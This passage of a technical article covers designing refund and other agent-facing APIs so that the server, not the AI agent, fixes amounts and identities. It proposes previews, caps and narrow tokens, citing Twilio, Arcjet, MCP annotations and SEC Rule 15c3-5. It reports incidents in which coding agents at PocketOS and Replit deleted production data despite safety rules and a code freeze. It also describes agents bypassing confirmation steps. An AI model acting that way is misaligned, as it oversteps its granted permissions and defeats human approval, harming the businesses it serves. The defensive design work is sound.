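The model can't supply a wrong value if the API has no parameter for it. *Rogue Agents*, from the messaging company Twilio, compares a language model to a browser. An online shop takes an item's identifier from the browser but looks up the price itself, because otherwise somebody could buy a truck for $1. Twilio's AI Assistants product treats identity the same way. When a model calls a tool, Twilio's software adds the user's identity in a separate header, which the model doesn't write and planted text therefore can't change. The developer's server can then use that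 identity to look up the user's phone number instead of accepting a number from the model.

The shop can redesign its `refund` operation along these lines. The server already knows which customer is logged in and how much it owes her, so the agent only has to indicate which refund it means. Gaikwad advises against demanding an identifier that an agent has no way to get, and recommends accepting a name or offering a lookup. The shop therefore adds an operation called `refunds_due_list`, which has no parameters and returns what the shop owes this customer:

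```json
{"refunds_due": [{
  "refund_ref": "rfd_7Q2K",
  "label": "Late delivery, order 10482213",
  "amount_owed_cents": 4500,
  "currency": "USD",
  "display_amount": "$45.00"
}]}
```

The agent copies a reference, such as `rfd_7Q2K`, from the customer's list into its next call. The server accepts only references on that list, so an invented one fails and the agent can't refund another customer's order. The agent can still choose the wrong item if the list has more than one, so each item has a readable label.

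A prefix such as `rfd_` stops the agent from putting the wrong kind of identifier in a field. Arcjet's *Designing a CLI for AI agents* describes a security company's command-line tool, in which every site identifier begins with `site_` and every team identifier with `team_`. The tool rejects a team identifier in a site field before it contacts the server. Prefixes like these wouldn't have helped PocketOS, because the agent supplied the right kind of identifier, one for a volume. That identifier, which began with `3d2c42fb`, didn't indicate that the volume held production data, but a label beside it might have.

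The field name `amount_owed_cents` addresses the original mistake, in which the agent read a bare `4500` as dollars. Gaikwad similarly recommends returning an amount of money with its currency. A model could still misread the amount, but it would have to ignore both the field name and the "$45.00" below it.

### A preview that fixes the content of the call

The shop can't remove the amount, because some customers agree to a partial refund. For these cases it can offer a preview, in which the server reports what a call would do without doing it. In Gaikwad's example, an agent previews archiving a project and learns that the call would close 14 tasks and notify six people, and that it is reversible. The agent then repeats the request without the preview setting to archive the project.

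The server has to produce the preview because only it has the records. Poehnelt's command-line tool for Google Workspace has a `--dry-run` option that checks a request on the user's computer without contacting the API. This check can catch a malformed value, but it couldn't reveal that a refund of 450,000 cents is a hundred times what the shop owes.

Gaikwad's example doesn't tie the preview to the request that follows, so an agent could preview a refund of $45.00 and then send one for $4,500.00, or skip the preview. Arcjet's tool comes closer. When a command would change a security rule, the tool lists the effects instead of running it, and prints the same command with `--confirm` added, to be used once a person has agreed. However, an agent can add `--confirm` on its first attempt, and Arcjet's usage examples for creating rules already include it.

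The shop can close this gap by storing the request on the server:

1. The agent calls `refund_preview` with the reference, a reason and, only for a partial refund, `amount_cents`.
2. The server refuses any amount above the sum owed. Otherwise, it stores the request, and returns a preview number and a description such as "Refund $45.00 to the card used for order 10482213. Remaining debt: $0.00."
3. The agent calls `refund_commit` with the preview number and nothing else.

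The agent can't change the amount between the second and third steps, because `refund_commit` has no field for it. The preview number expires after ten minutes, so a later task can't use it by mistake.

### Repeated calls and old information

If a call to `refund_commit` gets no response, the refund may or may not have gone through. Gaikwad recommends using idempotency keys to handle this. The server stores its first result under the key and, if the same key arrives again, returns that result instead of paying again. He also advises against storing a temporary failure as final, since a valid refund could then never go through, and says the server should reject a request that reuses a key with different content.

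An idempotency key is one more value that the model can get wrong. In the *RetryBench* tests described earlier, one model often failed to reuse the valid key when another had a more tempting label. In the redesigned operation, the preview number also serves as the key, so the agent has only one number to send. A looping agent could still request a new preview each time, and since each preview number is a new key, the key would not prevent repeated refunds. The server prevents them by subtracting earlier refunds from the sum owed.

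The record can also change between the preview and the payment. Suppose a clerk on the phone gives the customer $45.00 in store credit while the agent is preparing its refund. A precondition makes a call succeed only if the record is still in the state the caller saw. HTTP, the protocol web APIs use, supports this. The server gives each version of a record a tag, called an ETag, and the caller sends the tag back with the change in the `If-Match` header. If the record has a newer tag, the server refuses the change.

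Gaikwad recommends ETags for reads, so that an agent doesn't refetch unchanged data, but doesn't extend the advice to writes. The shop could store the tag with the preview and check it at `refund_commit`, so that the agent doesn't have to copy it. The tag should cover only the payment details, because otherwise a new delivery note on the order would block a correct refund.

### Delays, caps and narrow tokens

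These measures don't stop an unwanted refund whose values are right, like the one for the customer who only asked about her parcel. The shop can hold each refund for a few hours before sending the money, so that the customer or a clerk can cancel it.

A delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Crane said he had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so a 48-hour window would have been more than enough. One wrong refund among 50,000 might go unnoticed until the shop closes its accounts for the month. The shop also has to keep the agent from controlling the delay, because an undo period offers little protection if the agent's token can both schedule a deletion and make it final.

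An hourly cap on total refunds limits the loss from a fault that nobody notices. Suppose the shop issues 50,000 refunds a day averaging $60 each, or about $125,000 an hour. If a shared fault multiplied every refund by 100 and no other rule stopped them, the shop would pay out $12.5 million in an hour. With an hourly cap of $200,000, payments would stop after about a minute. The cap would also block correct refunds until somebody fixed the fault. It wouldn't stop five scattered errors of $4,455 each, which would add less than 1% to the day's total.

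Narrow tokens limit which operations a mistaken agent can reach. Railway offers tokens for an account, for one workspace, and for one project or a single environment within it. A token for only the staging environment shouldn't have been able to touch the production volume. But as Abdelwahab describes them, these scopes limit where a token works but not which operations it permits. Crane wanted a token that could only change domains. Railway's fourth option, intended for outside applications, does let a user grant more specific permissions.

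Gaikwad recommends credentials that are narrow, short-lived and easy to revoke. At the shop, an agent answering a question about a parcel would get a token that can only read orders, so it could not issue the unwanted refund. For a refund task, the agent could get the permission described earlier, which covers only one refund.

Railway's own MCP server offers only a fixed set of tools, which limits what an agent can do through it. But an agent that can read files and run commands may find a token and call the API directly, as the one at PocketOS did. Abdelwahab's further claim that the fixed set means an agent can't "go rogue" on the server is therefore too strong.

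### A precedent from stock trading

Stock markets had to deal with values sent by machines long before language models. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010. According to SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the rule applies to firms that trade directly on an exchange or give their customers direct access to one. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires controls that have close equivalents at the shop:

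| What the broker must do | What the shop could do |
|---|---|
| Reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset total | Set a daily total for each agent and for all agents together |
| Reject orders beyond a suitable price or size, singly or over a short period | Limit the size of one refund and the total paid in ten minutes |
| Reject orders that look like duplicates | Refuse a second refund for the same item |
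| Keep direct and exclusive control of the financial limits | Give no agent a token that can change a limit |
| Send reports of completed trades to surveillance staff immediately | Show refunds to staff as they happen |

The short-period limit could stop the ten $450.00 refunds in the earlier example, which a rule that checks each call separately would miss. The broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

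In *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), SEC staff say the rule covers orders typed by a trader as well as those generated by a program. They single out automation because its errors "can rapidly compound". A broker may use manual checks for an order that people handle entirely by hand, but needs automated checks if an electronic system takes part in carrying out the trade. These answers are the staff's views and don't have the force of a rule.

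The rule sets no amounts. The staff expect brokers to set limits using their own judgment of each customer's business, finances and trading patterns, document the choice, and keep checking that it still makes sense. A shop would have to do the same for each agent, since a limit that suits an agent handling late deliveries would be too low for one handling returned furniture.

The SEC rule is a better precedent for caps than for checks that find wrong values. If a customer wants 100 shares and her program orders 200, the order may well satisfy every limit. The SEC designed the rule mainly to protect brokers and markets from large losses, and a shop that copied it would get the same kind of protection.

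### What the IETF draft and MCP's annotations add

Many of the measures above appear in Gaikwad's draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. No IETF group has adopted the draft, and the June 2026 version expires on 1 January 2027. The draft is informational, so words like "SHOULD" in it are guidance for API designers, not protocol requirements.

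Gaikwad mainly recommends replacing written warnings with fields that software can act on. A developer would mark an operation as irreversible or as needing confirmation, so that ordinary code can enforce a rule about it. Models follow written warnings such as "call this carefully" inconsistently.

He applies the idea to errors too. The server should report every invalid field at once and indicate whether the agent may retry. In his example, an agent learns that `priority` must be "low", "medium" or "high". Such an error helps only an agent that already knew the right value, as with the range errors described earlier. If a refund exceeds the sum owed, the shop's error could instead direct the agent to `refunds_due_list`, which gives the right amount.

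The redesign turns the shop's one operation into three, which conflicts with other advice in the draft. Gaikwad recommends combining common steps into one operation, because every extra call is another decision for the agent, and he warns that agents choose tools much less accurately when they have hundreds to choose from. The shop could reduce the three operations to two for ordinary refunds by paying exactly what it owes without a preview, and keep the preview for partial refunds.

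MCP has its own machine-readable warnings, called tool annotations. A Model Context Protocol blog post (2026) lists four that describe how a tool behaves. The last column of the table below shows suitable settings for `refund_commit`.

| Annotation | Meaning | Default | `refund_commit` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something | True | True |
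| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False | True |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside systems | True | True |

A tool whose developer sets no annotations gets the most cautious default values. An agent's software can use the annotations to skip confirmation for a tool that only reads data, show a warning before a destructive one, or decide whether to retry after a failure. A policy engine can combine them with other information, for example to block tools that connect to external systems once the agent has read private data.

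The annotations can't enforce anything. A server could mark a tool as read-only and still delete files, so the specification requires client software to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. If the shop had mistakenly marked its original `refund` operation as idempotent, an agent's software might have repeated a call after a timeout and paid the customer twice. Where an operator needs a guarantee, Model Context Protocol recommends network controls or sandboxing (running a program in an isolated environment).

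An annotation also applies to the whole tool, so it can't distinguish a right value from a wrong one. A refund of $45.00 and one of $4,500.00 carry the same four settings. Annotations wouldn't have affected the PocketOS deletion, because the agent called Railway's API directly. Many servers don't set annotations, and no MCP client displays them when it asks a user to approve a call. A group that includes Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI is considering whether to add annotations to a tool's responses and whether software should evaluate some of them during a session.

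### Whole JSON payloads or separate options

For command-line tools, Poehnelt recommends letting an agent send the whole request as one block of JSON, because JSON can express nested data and matches the API's schema. He would keep separate options, such as `--title "My Doc"`, for human users.

Microsoft's *Don’t rewrite your CLI for agents* (2026) tested this advice in July 2026 with two versions of an imaginary deployment tool. One accepted only separate options and the other only JSON, but both used the same validation code. Each of five models had to set up two connected services with more than 30 values, and made five attempts with each version.

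| Model | Correct with options | Correct with JSON | Cost per task, options | Cost per task, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | $0.08 | $0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | $0.05 | $0.47 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | $0.05 | $0.54 |
| MAI-Code-1-Flash | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | $0.01 | $0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | $0.03 | $0.23 |

JSON cost between 4 and 11 times as much as separate options, mostly because the agents had to retry. Microsoft attributes the results partly to the way that separate options narrow what a model can write, but the shell that runs the commands seems to explain more. The main test ran in PowerShell on Windows, where agents struggled to write JSON's many quotation marks in a form that the shell would pass on intact. In all three of Haiku's failures, the JSON was correct but never got through the shell. When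 Sonnet 4.6 repeated the task in Bash on a Mac, JSON cost only 1.5 times as much.

The test is therefore good evidence against sending JSON through PowerShell, but it doesn't show much about tool calls in general, because an MCP call doesn't pass through a shell, as Poehnelt himself points out. The sample was also small, and even 25 correct attempts out of 25 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 11%. Because every attempt with separate options succeeded, JSON could not have done better.

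Neither format prevents an agent from sending a wrong value. Both versions of Microsoft's tool would presumably accept a request for 30 copies of a service when the agent should have asked for three. The number of fields matters more than the format. Poehnelt's tool passes the full request to Google's API, which is convenient but lets the model set anything the API accepts. The shop's `refund_preview` has three parameters, one of them optional, and would restrict the model just as much in either format.

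### When the agent approves its own preview

An agent may approve a preview without noticing the mistake, because it can misunderstand the preview in the same way as the call. The preview does show the value in another form, so an agent that wrote `450000` may notice the mistake when it sees "$4,500.00". But neither Gaikwad nor Arcjet reports how often a preview leads an agent to correct itself.

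Telling the agent to wait for a person isn't enough either. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies while a user named Lemkin was testing it. Fortune (2025) reported, based on Lemkin's posts, that the agent did this during a declared "code and action freeze" and against explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. Crane likewise said that PocketOS had given its agent written safety rules. In both cases, the agent still had the access it needed to do the damage.

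A confirmation therefore protects the shop only if the agent can't supply it. Arcjet relies on the agent to show the planned changes to the user and wait for an answer, and its server can't verify that anyone saw them. Arcjet accepts that its confirmation step doesn't replace permission checks on the server. For a refund that needs approval, the shop could require a manager to log in separately and approve the stored preview on a page that the agent's token can't open. `refund_commit` would then reject any preview without that approval. The approval page should show the refund next to the sum owed, as the clerk's screen did.

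People also tire of confirming actions. According to Model Context Protocol, developers of autonomous agents tend to treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing instead. Sandboxing can protect the files on a computer, but it can't contain a refund, which takes effect at the bank. A better option for the shop is to ask for approval less often. If the server sets the refund amount from the order record, a manager has no amount to correct, so only exceptions need approval, such as a goodwill payment above the sum owed. If these made up one refund in 500, managers would see 100 requests a day, compared with 1,000 under the $500 approval limit in the earlier example.

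Payments and emails are harder to make safe because nobody can reliably recall them. The closest substitute for undo is a delay before sending. A shop can hold a card refund overnight, or an email for a minute or two, without much inconvenience. But a customer making an urgent payment may not accept any delay. When an agent makes her first payment to a new account, the bank could instead cap the amount at a sum she could afford to lose and ask her to approve anything larger.

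A cap doesn't protect private data in an email, since a single message can reveal all of it. The shop has to restrict the recipient instead, for example by having the server use the address on the customer's account and giving the agent no address field.
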